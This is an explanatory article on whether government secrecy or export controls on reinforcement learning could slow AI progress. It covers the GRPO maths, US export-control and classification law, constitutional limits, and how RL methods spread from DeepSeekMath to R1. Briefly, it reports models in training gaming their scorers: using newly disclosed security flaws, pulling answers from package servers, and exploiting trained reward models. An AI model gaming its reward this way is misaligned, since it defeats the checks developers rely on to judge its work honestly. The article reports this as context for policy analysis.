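# Could government secrecy or export controls on reinforcement learning slow progress toward advanced AI?

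## What is reinforcement learning, and which parts of it could a government restrict?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a training method in which a model tries actions, receives a score (the reward) for each, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Researchers developed it over several decades, largely on games and robots. Developers now use it on a large scale to train language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, to reason through long problems and carry out work on a computer.

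Governments already have two ways to hold back a sensitive technology. They can classify research, which limits access to people with a security clearance, or they can impose export controls, which require a licence before listed goods, software or technical information go to foreign countries or persons. Either could in principle apply to RL, but applying them is difficult because RL includes a few formulas in public papers, software, a stock of practice tasks, a great deal of computing, and the experience of practitioners, all of which spread at very different speeds.

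### How it works on a language model

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to calculate probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) in a piece of text. Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. In post-training, which includes RL, developers adjust the same weights to make the model's behaviour more useful.

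A round of RL begins with a task. The model writes several attempts at it, choosing tokens partly at random so that the attempts differ. A scorer gives each attempt a number. A training program then changes the weights slightly, so that the model becomes more likely to write the attempts that scored well and less likely to write the others. The policy gradient, the formula underneath most RL on language models, gives the direction of that change:

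$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,A(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\right]$$

In this equation, $x$ is the task, $y$ is an attempt, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ writes that attempt. Training adjusts the weights to raise $J$, the average reward. The last term is the direction in which to move the weights to make $y$ more likely. The advantage, $A$, measures how much better the attempt did than the model's usual performance on the task. The weights move in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over many tasks and attempts.

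RL methods differ a good deal in how they estimate $A$. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network to predict the expected score, and that network is typically about as large as the model itself. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced for a mathematics model, drops the second network and compares the attempts with one another. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the version for answers that are simply right or wrong, in which attempt $i$ has reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0:

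$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the task is to multiply 17 by 24, and that only the first of four attempts ends in 408. The scores are 1, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25. The first attempt lies 0.75 above the mean and the others 0.25 below it, so the variance is (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433. Division gives an advantage of 1.73 for the first attempt and −0.58 for each of the other three. (Some software divides by three instead of four when it computes the variance, which yields 1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

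The update raises the probability of every token in the first attempt with a strength of 1.73 and lowers the probability of every token in each failed attempt with a strength of 0.58. The four advantages add up to zero, so probability moves from the failures to the success. The score doesn't show which lines of the working were right, so if the successful attempt contained a mistake that a later mistake cancelled out, the update makes both more likely. Two safeguards keep one lucky attempt from changing the model too much. Shifting a token's probability past a set limit brings no further gain in the training objective, and a penalty discourages drift away from a reference copy of the model.

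When all four attempts fail, or all four succeed, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need a supply of tasks that the model solves only some of the time. Rare successes get the most weight. One correct attempt among 64, for example, gets an advantage of 7.94. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this extra weight as one of the method's biases. It also explains why developers often run GRPO with far more attempts per task than other methods, since GRPO judges each attempt only by comparing it with the others.

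DeepSeek has continued to use GRPO. The company applied it at larger scale in DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning model of January 2025. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using it, with settings similar to the earlier ones, to train specialist models that the company then merged into one.

### Human preferences and checkable tasks

The scorer can be a stand-in for human opinion or a mechanical check, and the two lead to different kinds of training.

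In RL from human preferences, people read pairs of answers and pick the better one. The developer trains a separate reward model to predict those choices and uses its predictions as scores. Developers have used this method to make chatbots helpful and polite. It needs a steady supply of human judgement, and the score is only a prediction of what people would like.

In RL on checkable tasks, a program checks whether the answer matches the known solution or the code passes its tests. No person has to read the attempts, so a developer with more computing power can run more of them. The limit is finding tasks that a program can score. According to SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip and AI industries, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 improved most in fields with verifiable answers.

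Such tasks come in environments, which Brown (2025), in *RL Environments at Scale*, describes as reusable combinations of tasks, a harness (the software through which the model acts) and rewards. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how the company makes them in bulk. For coding tasks, it starts from real working sessions of its staff and partners, or from public code repositories. One AI agent checks whether a project runs in an isolated container and designs a task with tests. A second agent sets up the container, several more attempt the task, and an independent agent inspects their attempts for errors and loopholes. The inspection matters because models in training exploit weak scorers. DeepSeek saw its agents use recently disclosed security flaws and extract answers from servers that distribute software packages. At the peak, the company needed millions of containers at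 once, which it ran on machines outside its pool of AI training chips.

DeepSeek introduced no new training algorithm for this model and attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" in post-training to better data and environments. This is a developer's judgement about its own model, and it assumes an algorithm that already worked well. Still, DeepSeek's account suggests that a restriction would have to cover data and environments.

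### Why RL matters at the frontier

Until recently, RL was a small final step in training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* dates the era of pretraining to between 2018 and 2023, when OpenAI increased pretraining about a millionfold from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Developers then began training pretrained models with large amounts of RL. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis still judged that AI companies were spending little on RL compared with pretraining. By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis reported that major gains in ability were coming from using more computing power for RL. Barber and Denain, writing in the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, call RL environments central to how frontier companies train their models. They cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion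 on environments within a year.

RL lets a model do some tasks that it could not do before, no matter how long it was given to think. Epoch AI accepts part of the objection that RL merely draws out what a model can already do with more thinking time. It says that when a model can solve a task at all, letting it think for longer often seems to be a more efficient use of compute than RL.

Few figures exist for RL's share of training compute, and they use different denominators. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining and 5,000 for all post-training, about 0.2% of the total. DeepSeek also transferred reasoning ability into V3 from its R1 series, and the 5,000 hours presumably exclude the compute used to train R1. *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the paper on the next generation, lists greater post-training compute among the main advances. A blogger's summary,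 *DeepSeek V3.2*, puts the RL stage at more than 10% of pretraining compute.

The highest shares come from Cursor, an American maker of coding tools. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that Cursor scaled RL twentyfold on the same base model and used more compute for post-training than for pretraining that base model. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor reports a share of 85% for "additional training and RL". That category probably includes some further pretraining, since the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes such a phase before RL in the previous version.

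None of these figures comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and Epoch AI describes the data on RL scaling as thin. Counts of arithmetic operations also understate RL's share of chip time. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that RL uses 5 to 20% of a chip's peak speed and pretraining uses 15 to 35%, so the same number of operations takes longer in RL. It is unclear how RL's share of compute will change. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best RL share for one tiny model rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. In the mathematical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share rises and later falls.

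RL has not replaced pretraining, however. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2024, the V4 models on 32 to 33 trillion, and V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion. Even if a government stopped all progress in RL, developers could still improve models through pretraining.

### Seven things a rule could target

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines algorithmic insights as the new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. This definition excludes compute, raw datasets and finished models. A government could restrict more than this, and for RL it would have seven possible targets.

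1. Published ideas are the methods that papers, talks and textbooks already describe, the GRPO formula among them. Anyone can copy them by reading, and a later ban cannot recall the copies.
2. Unpublished know-how covers the settings, fixes and failed experiments that a developer keeps to itself, together with tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and which papers do not convey. A tuning trick fits into one conversation, whereas a complete training pipeline can take tens of thousands of lines of code and is much harder to carry off.
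3. Code is the software that runs the cycle of attempts, scores and updates. A copy takes moments, and Prime Intellect, the company whose tools Brown presents, already offers outsiders an RL library and a hub for environments.
4. Environments and data are the tasks, the simulated workplaces and the scoring programs. The files copy as easily as code, but a collection that a company has built from its own users' work and its own models' failures has no public original, so a competitor must steal it or build a substitute.
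5. Model weights are the finished product, including whatever RL has added, and whoever holds the file can run the model or train it further. Copies are exact, and once a developer releases weights openly others build on them, as Cursor did when it based Composer 2 and 2.5 on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot.
6. Compute means the chips and data centres that produce the attempts, score them and update the model. Nobody can download a chip, so a buyer whom a rule shuts out has to smuggle, rent or manufacture it.
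7. People are the researchers and engineers who hold the know-how. Nobody can duplicate them, but they change employers, cross borders and talk, and the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated leaks through people as highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill.

These targets overlap. A training recipe may exist at once as code, as an internal document and in its developers' memories, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief can target any of the three. A rule that restricts one form achieves little while the others circulate. RL environments are also hard to classify, because the design of a good scorer is know-how while the tasks are closer to data. A control written for "algorithms" might miss environments altogether, and with them the part of post-training that, according to DeepSeek, currently brings most of the improvement.

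The targets also depend on one another. Someone who steals a weight file can use the model at once. A stolen recipe is useless without compute, data and skilled engineers, but with them it may improve every later model the thief builds. However, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that techniques applied after pretraining are often cheap, so small teams can use them to strengthen base models that are already public. This applies more to modest RL runs than to Cursor's, where post-training cost more than pretraining.

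### Three kinds of delay

"Slowing AI" can mean three things, and a single rule may affect each to a different degree. In each case, the delay is how much later a group reaches a given level of ability under the rule than it would have without it.

A delay to a rival state slows developers in a particular country, usually China in current American debates. A delay to the frontier slows development of the most capable systems anywhere, and so postpones the arrival of advanced AI. A delay to smaller actors slows everyone else who builds or studies these models: universities, start-ups, volunteers who work on open-weight models (those whose weights anyone may download), and companies in non-rival countries.

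A secrecy rule can also slow AI progress while shrinking the lead of the country that imposes it. Suppose a rival trails the frontier by eight months, and the rule delays the rival by four months and the frontier developers by six. The most advanced systems would arrive half a year late, but the rival would then trail by only six months. People who want AI to advance more slowly might welcome that rule, while people who want to protect a national advantage would oppose it.

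The American chip controls are an example of a measure aimed at delaying a rival without slowing the frontier. From 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-design tools to Chinese buyers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes the purpose as keeping the semiconductors for very large training runs from adversaries. A leading developer in California or a start-up in Berlin can buy the same chips as before, but a Chinese developer must use weaker ones or find a way around the controls. To the extent that the controls work, they delay Chinese developers without slowing the frontier, as long as the leading developers are outside China.

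The effect of export controls on chips depends on how they are drafted. A version that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers and, by Caputo's account, limited most of them to 50,000 advanced chips a year unless the buyers met demanding security requirements. That limit could also have delayed companies and universities in countries that Washington did not regard as rivals.

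## Which laws could keep reinforcement-learning research secret or control its export?

Two hypothetical documents show how United States law applies to RL. The first is a paper that researchers at a Californian university, funded by a private donor, plan to post online. It describes a better way to estimate the advantage in GRPO. The second is an American company's unpublished training recipe for its latest model, which consists of the settings, the scoring programs and the notes on failed runs. Neither project used government money or data.

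As of late 2026, no law makes the recipe or the paper secret, and both can be sent to most of the world without a licence. The government could fairly easily restrict the recipe's export by adding an entry to an existing control list. The paper is much better protected, because the export regulations exclude published research and the Constitution makes it very hard to forbid publication in advance.

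### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers dual-use technology, which has civilian uses as well as military or similar ones. According to Cremean (2025), in the law-journal note *AI Export Controls*, the Act gives authority to the Department of Commerce, whose Bureau of Industry and Security writes the Export Administration Regulations. These include the Commerce Control List of restricted items. The State Department has separate rules for weapons, and these would probably cover an RL system designed for a missile.

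The regulations define technology as the information necessary to develop, produce, use or maintain an item. It can take the form of a document, a formula or a conversation. The recipe fits this definition, but no entry on the list describes it, so the company can send it to most countries without a licence. However, Cremean notes that controls on end users and end uses apply even to unlisted American items. For example, the company would need a licence to send the recipe to an embargoed country or to a Chinese firm on the Entity List, the department's register of restricted foreign parties.

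The regulations no longer apply to the paper once it is published. Unclassified information counts as published when anyone may obtain it and pass it on, and posting it on an open website is enough. The exclusion also covers a manuscript intended for publication, so the Californian group could send a draft to a co-author in Beijing.

A further exclusion, for fundamental research, protects work that has not yet been written up. It applies to research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, if the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national-security reasons. The group would lose this protection if it gave its donor a veto over publication. Company researchers can also use the exclusion when they are free to publish, but it does not cover a recipe that the company keeps as a trade secret. The company could still remove the recipe from export control by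 releasing it publicly.

The policy behind the research exclusion dates from National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in September 1985. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded research, the government should classify it. The directive makes an exception for statutory restrictions, and a later president can revoke the directive.

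The Bureau can also narrow the exclusions by amending its own regulations, as it has done for some published encryption software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reprints the encryption entries, which include a note on technical assistance. Under that note, someone who uses American technology to help develop controlled encryption products may need authorisation even if the algorithm is in the public domain. A similar note for RL would not restrict the Californian paper but could require its authors to get a licence before helping a foreign company implement the method.

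When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the regulations treat the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, known as a deemed export. If the Bureau listed RL training technology and required a licence for China, the company would need one before a Chinese engineer on a work visa in San Francisco could read its training methods. It would not need one if the engineer were a permanent resident of the United States. Anyone could read the published paper without a licence.

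In November 2018 the Bureau asked for comments on which emerging technologies it should control, and it included reinforcement learning in its list of AI categories. It did not go on to add an entry on RL to the export control list. Before the Bureau controls an emerging technology, the Act requires it to weigh how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread abroad. Cremean argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, and that agencies have imposed few of them for this reason.

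If the Bureau changed its mind, it could move quickly. Cremean finds that courts generally defer to export-control decisions, and the Bureau often issues rules before taking comments. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the November 2026 rule on renting chips through foreign data centres was due to take effect on the day of publication, with 60 days for comments afterwards. The Bureau could therefore list the recipe within months. The listing would restrict transfers to foreign recipients, but American citizens could still share the recipe among themselves.

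### Classification, patents and nuclear secrets

Ordinary classification does not apply to private work done without government funding. Under Executive Order 13526 of 2009, officials may classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces by or for the government. The order also bars them from classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. If a company trained a model under a defence contract, the government could classify the results, but neither the paper nor the recipe comes from such a contract.

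Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the government has no standing authority to classify AI research. They expect courts to require a new statute under the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of great economic or political significance. Their doubts about the legal basis for classification are more convincing because they consider it a sound policy and work for organisations concerned with the dangers of AI.

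They also warn that normal rule-making may be too slow for AI. White House review of a proposed rule can take up to 90 days, public comment usually takes another 30 to 60, and review of the final rule can take 90 more. Together, these steps can take seven or eight months, not counting drafting. Congress could exempt a new agency from them, and the exceptions for military and foreign affairs might apply even if it doesn't.

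The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private, unfunded work, but only through patent applications. When a defence agency considers an invention dangerous to disclose, the Patent Office can order the applicant to keep it secret and withhold the patent. The government has had some form of this power since 1917 and used it against academic cryptographers in the 1970s. An order lasts a year, and the government can renew it repeatedly. The inventor may claim compensation, and breaking the order is a crime.

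If the Californian group applied for a patent before posting its paper, the government could order it not to publish. The group can avoid this by not applying or by posting the paper first, since American law lets inventors file up to a year after publication. The Act poses little risk to the company as long as it keeps its recipe a trade secret.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 goes furthest. It created a category called restricted data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and on the use of that material to produce energy. Such data are "born secret", meaning they are secret as soon as someone creates them, without any official review, and stay secret until the government declassifies them. The rule applies to professors without grants as well as to weapons laboratories.

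The Atomic Energy Act does not cover RL. An RL environment that scored a model's warhead designs might contain restricted data, but only because of the warheads. Congress would have to pass a similar statute for AI, and Mark and Scher treat the Act as a ready precedent. They acknowledge that enforcement would be harder for AI, which has much lower physical barriers, whereas a bomb-maker needs materials that the public cannot buy.

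A born-secret rule would also be hard to apply to a general method. A physicist could usually tell whether a result concerned nuclear weapons. But the Californian group's result might improve a coding assistant, a robot or an advertising system, and the group would have to wait for an official to release it for any of these uses. Congress faced a milder form of this problem with nuclear energy. In 1954 it revised the Act so that scientists could share restricted data with the industry that would build civilian reactors. An RL statute would affect a large civilian industry that already exists.

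### The constitutional limit

A statute banning publication of the Californian paper would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. The ban would be a prior restraint, a government bar on speech before it takes place, and American courts presume prior restraints unconstitutional.

The closest case on computer science, *Bernstein*, concerned encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the early 1990s and wanted to publish its source code and a paper. The government classed such software as a munition and required an export licence. A federal district court ruled in 1996 that this licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed in 1999. The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion when it decided to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its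 rules before the rehearing. *Bernstein* therefore binds no later court, though judges may find its reasoning persuasive.

That reasoning depended on the fact that programmers read source code to learn how a method works. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train AI models, since engineers write and discuss them, but probably does not protect model weights, since they are instructions to a machine. On this view, the paper has strong protection. Protection for the recipe is less certain, because it is company property and courts may protect commercial research less.

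In the government's best-known case on secret science, *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a district court in Wisconsin forbade the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The court relied on the Atomic Energy Act, even though the writer had pieced the article together largely from public sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, so no higher court ruled on the order. Mark and Scher describe the case as the only one in which a court has directly addressed born-secret information.

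The usual test for blocking publication comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under Justice Potter Stewart's concurring opinion, a court may block publication only if it will "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. A concurrence has less authority than a majority ruling, but later discussions commonly treat Stewart's wording as the standard.

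Applying this test to AI, Mark and Scher argue that academic research is protected speech, and that enforcing a classification scheme against someone about to publish would be a classic prior restraint. Such enforcement would be lawful, they write, only if the government could prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Judges in the nuclear cases knew what the bomb had done, but in September 2025 Mark and Scher saw no comparable demonstration for AI. They also found no clear precedent for stopping publication on the basis of speculative risks, even existential ones.

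The Californian paper would be a weak candidate for such an order even if a judge accepted that advanced AI is dangerous. It could contribute to a disaster only if someone combined it with a capable base model, tasks and chips, and then misused the resulting system or lost control of it. The government's best reply is the *Progressive* ruling. The judge accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide and that a country would still need a large industrial programme to build the bomb. He forbade publication partly because the article might help a medium-sized nation build it faster. A court that followed his reasoning could treat faster progress toward dangerous AI as sufficient harm, though it would probably want evidence that this particular paper would speed up that progress considerably.

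Narrower controls are easier to defend in court. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving conflict, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. In *United States v. Alavi* (2008), a district court let a prosecution for exporting nuclear-reactor simulation software go ahead, despite the defendant's argument that code is speech. Both cases concerned providing something to particular recipients, so they support requiring a licence to send the recipe to a Chinese company more than they support banning publication of the paper.

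The government anticipated the constitutional objection in the encryption entry on the Commerce Control List, which includes a note that it controls encryption software for its "functional capacity" and not for any informational value. Regulators could make the same claim about RL training software, because it performs a function when a computer runs it. The claim is hard to make about a paper, which has no effect until a person reads and applies it.

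According to Mark and Scher, a licensing scheme that makes speakers seek permission must also meet four procedural requirements: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify refusal. A scheme with these safeguards might survive a legal challenge if it covered model releases, but extending it to every RL paper would revive the dispute in *Bernstein*.

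### Entry 4E091

The Bureau's control for advanced AI models covered weights rather than methods. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which also set the tiered limits on chip sales, created entry 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the Bureau considered training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance.

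The Bureau of Industry and Security said it chose to control weights because basic model architectures and supporting code are often public, or are easier for a competitor to reverse-engineer than new weights are to train. Entry 4E091 would therefore have had no effect on the Californian paper, and little or none on the company's recipe.

Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* reports that exporters would have needed a licence for every destination, with a presumption of refusal for most destinations. Later training such as fine-tuning counted towards the threshold of 10^26 operations, so RL would have counted too. The entry also applied to weights that foreign developers produced abroad on chips subject to American export controls. The Bureau believed that no existing model met the criteria.

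Published weights were exempt, and so were closed models trained with fewer operations than the published model that used the most. A closed model built on published weights was exempt if the additional training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher. For example, if a developer added 1.5 × 10^25 operations of RL to a published model trained with 2 × 10^26, the new weights would have been exempt because the addition was below 10%, even though it exceeded 10^25 operations. A developer that used more computation for RL than went into the original pretraining, as Cursor did, could have lost this exemption if the totals were large enough.

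The threshold was also a poor fit for RL because it counted operations, and a modest amount of RL can add a good deal to what a model can do while adding little to that count.

The entry never took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler told enforcement officials not to apply it in the meantime. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally removed both entry 4E091 and the related provision on weights produced abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The control was never tested in practice, so it provides no evidence on whether controlling weights would slow anyone down.

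### Defining reinforcement learning in a rule

Entry 4E091 at least had a number that exporters could check, whereas a control on RL would have to describe a method. A broad definition could cover any training that makes a model's high-scoring actions more likely, while a narrow one might cover only policy-gradient training of language models. The table compares what each would cover.

| Training practice | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
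|---|---|---|
| GRPO on a language model | Covered | Covered |
| Fine-tuning a language model on its own best answers | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Training on stored pairs of better and worse answers | Debatable | Not covered |
| Distillation from a model that has had RL | Not covered | Not covered |
| A robot arm that learns to grip by trial and error | Covered | Not covered |
| A shop's recommendation system that learns from clicks | Covered | Not covered |

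A developer could easily avoid the narrow definition by fine-tuning a model on its own best answers. The model writes several answers to each task, a program discards the wrong ones, and the developer trains the model to predict the remaining answers token by token, as in pretraining. Engineers call this rejection sampling or expert iteration, and many would not describe it as RL.

Yet when answers are simply right or wrong, it pushes the model in the same average direction as GRPO. Let $p$ be the probability that the model solves a particular task, which is the sum of its probabilities for all the correct answers. It follows that

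$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \mid \text{right}\right] = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \mid \text{wrong}\right] = -\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{1-p}$$

The left-hand equation gives the average change in weights that makes a right answer more likely, and the right-hand equation gives the average change that makes a wrong answer more likely. The two changes point in opposite directions, so making right answers more likely and making wrong answers less likely both move the weights towards a higher $p$.

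In the earlier multiplication task, one answer in four is right and $p$ is 0.25. Fine-tuning on the right answer gives an average push of 1 / 0.25, or 4 times $\nabla_\theta\, p$. GRPO, with advantages of 1.73 and −0.58, gives 1.73 × 4 + 3 × 0.58 × 1.33, or about 9.2 times $\nabla_\theta\, p$. Both push in the same direction, but GRPO's push is 2.3 times as strong. The developer can remove this difference by changing the step size.

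GRPO and rejection sampling match exactly only on average, for one task and freshly written answers. Over many tasks, they give different weight to hard and easy ones, and they also diverge if the developer keeps training on old answers. GRPO may well work better in practice, but a rule that restricted only GRPO would leave developers with rejection sampling as a close substitute. Covering both would require restricting any training on answers that a program has scored, which includes much routine data filtering.

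Regulators can avoid some of this trouble by defining an application instead of a method. In January 2020 the Bureau placed controls on software for training neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images automatically, and it listed the specific functions that software had to have to be covered. Companies could tell whether the control applied to their product, but it covered very little of AI.

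The November 2026 rule takes a similar approach to recommendation systems, which it exempts from its limits on remote computing. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an exempt system's only purpose, in both design and use, must be to sort or recommend commercial goods, services or content. Any system that generates new content is excluded, so a shop's model that both chose products and wrote their descriptions would presumably not qualify. An RL rule would need similar boundaries for robots, games, logistics and every other field that uses RL, and companies would keep combining these categories.

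### Intrusion software and China's export catalogue

The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, has tried to control a software technique. In December 2013 its members agreed to restrict tools and technology related to intrusion software, which evades a computer's defences to extract data or change how programs run. They were targeting companies that sold surveillance tools to repressive governments.

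Security researchers use much of the same knowledge to find and repair flaws. When the Bureau proposed an American version in May 2015, researchers objected that they might need licences to report a flaw to a foreign software maker or discuss it with a foreign colleague. The Bureau delayed the rule, and in 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

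A Wassenaar entry on RL could take as long to draft, and RL has far more civilian users. The Californian paper would still be exempt, because the arrangement excludes basic scientific research and information in the public domain. Members apply the controls through their own laws, and China is not a member.

China has its own catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added technology for recommending personalised information based on data analysis. A Chinese company needs a licence to transfer restricted technology abroad by sale, licensing or technical services, even if the state did not fund the work.

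The 2020 addition describes what the technology does, not how it is trained. Recommendation systems often learn by RL, so the addition may cover some RL know-how without naming the method. It also restricts the export of a kind of system that the American rule of November 2026 exempts. The catalogue has not stopped Chinese developers from publishing RL research on language models. DeepSeek published a description of GRPO in 2024 and has since published papers on its later training methods.

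## How fast has reinforcement-learning knowledge spread?

In September 2024 OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 but chose not to publish the RL method behind it, which is much of what a secrecy rule would have required. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which scored about as well in mathematics, and published the weights and a description of the training. These events are the closest thing to an experiment on how long secrecy about RL holds competitors back, but the evidence is messy because DeepSeek had published the central formula used in R1's training seven months before o1 appeared.

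### From DeepSeekMath to R1

Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (February 2024). They used it to raise the score of a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) on a set of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. They had already trained the model on 120 billion tokens of mathematical text from the web, which gave it much of its ability. A gain of five points gave competitors little reason to reorganise their research around RL.

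OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which credited the model's success to a large-scale RL algorithm and showed that accuracy kept rising with more RL and more thinking time. According to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, o1 correctly answered 74% of the questions on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad. In a talk posted that October, three OpenAI researchers described in general terms how the model had learned to split problems into steps and correct its errors. OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm, the tasks or the scoring.

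Outsiders began to guess how reasoning models were trained. By November the Chinese company Alibaba had released the weights of one, QwQ-32B-Preview, but had not fully explained how it trained the model. Two months later, DeepSeek published an account of how it trained its own reasoning model.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO to the base version of its 671-billion-parameter V3 model, without first training it on worked examples. Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 attempts at each. A program scored each attempt on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning was in the required format. DeepSeek avoided trained reward models for these tasks because it had found that the model being trained learns to exploit them. During 10,400 steps of training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

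R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model, fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples, ran RL, fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples and ran RL again. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1. It was slightly ahead on one set of programming problems (65.9% to 63.4%) but behind on graduate-level science questions (71.5% to 75.7%) and on a test of code editing (53.3% to 61.7%). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had difficulty reaching the model from mainland China, so small differences mean little.

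R1 came out 130 days after the first version of o1 and about five weeks after the version it matched. Neither interval measures how long a secret took to leak, because DeepSeek was extending its own work. R1 uses the same formula for the advantage as DeepSeekMath, and at least eight of the eleven DeepSeekMath authors are among R1's 18 core contributors. In the eleven months between DeepSeekMath and R1, DeepSeek built a base model almost a hundred times larger, replaced the trained scorer with simple checks and let the model write far longer answers. DeepSeek may have learned little more from o1 than that the work was worth scaling up.

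DeepSeek says training R1 took 147,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which would cost $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It released this figure only in September 2025, when *Nature* published a longer version of the paper. The figure excludes preparatory experiments on a smaller model, salaries and, most importantly, the base model, V3. Training R1 took only about 5.5% as many chip-hours as pretraining V3, so a group without a comparable base model could not have produced R1 for $294,000.

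Another Chinese company, Moonshot, released its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1, according to morluto, a blogger. In *Kimi k1.5* (2025), Moonshot said it was reporting its training practice because earlier published work "has not produced competitive results". This is some evidence that OpenAI's secrecy had worked for a few months. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot trained its model without a second network to predict scores. It also avoided scorers that mark each step of the reasoning. The two teams may have heard some of the same rumours, but their simultaneous results suggest that any strong team with a good base model could find a workable method once it knew that the effort would be worthwhile.

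### News, papers and people

The fact that RL works would be the hardest thing to keep secret. Anyone who paid for ChatGPT in September 2024 could see that o1 solved problems that earlier models could not. To hide that, a government would have to block the sale of the product as well as publication of the method, and the developer would lose the revenue from it.

Researchers could learn the details of new methods from papers, and those details spread faster once a famous model had used them. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and to R1's success. The method also spread from China to America. *Reasoning Beyond Limits*, a survey from March 2025, describes SWE-RL, a project in which researchers at Meta used GRPO to teach a model to repair software. They scored each attempt by comparing it with the human programmers' fix. The model solved 41.0% of the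 problems on a standard test, the best result at the time for a medium-sized model.

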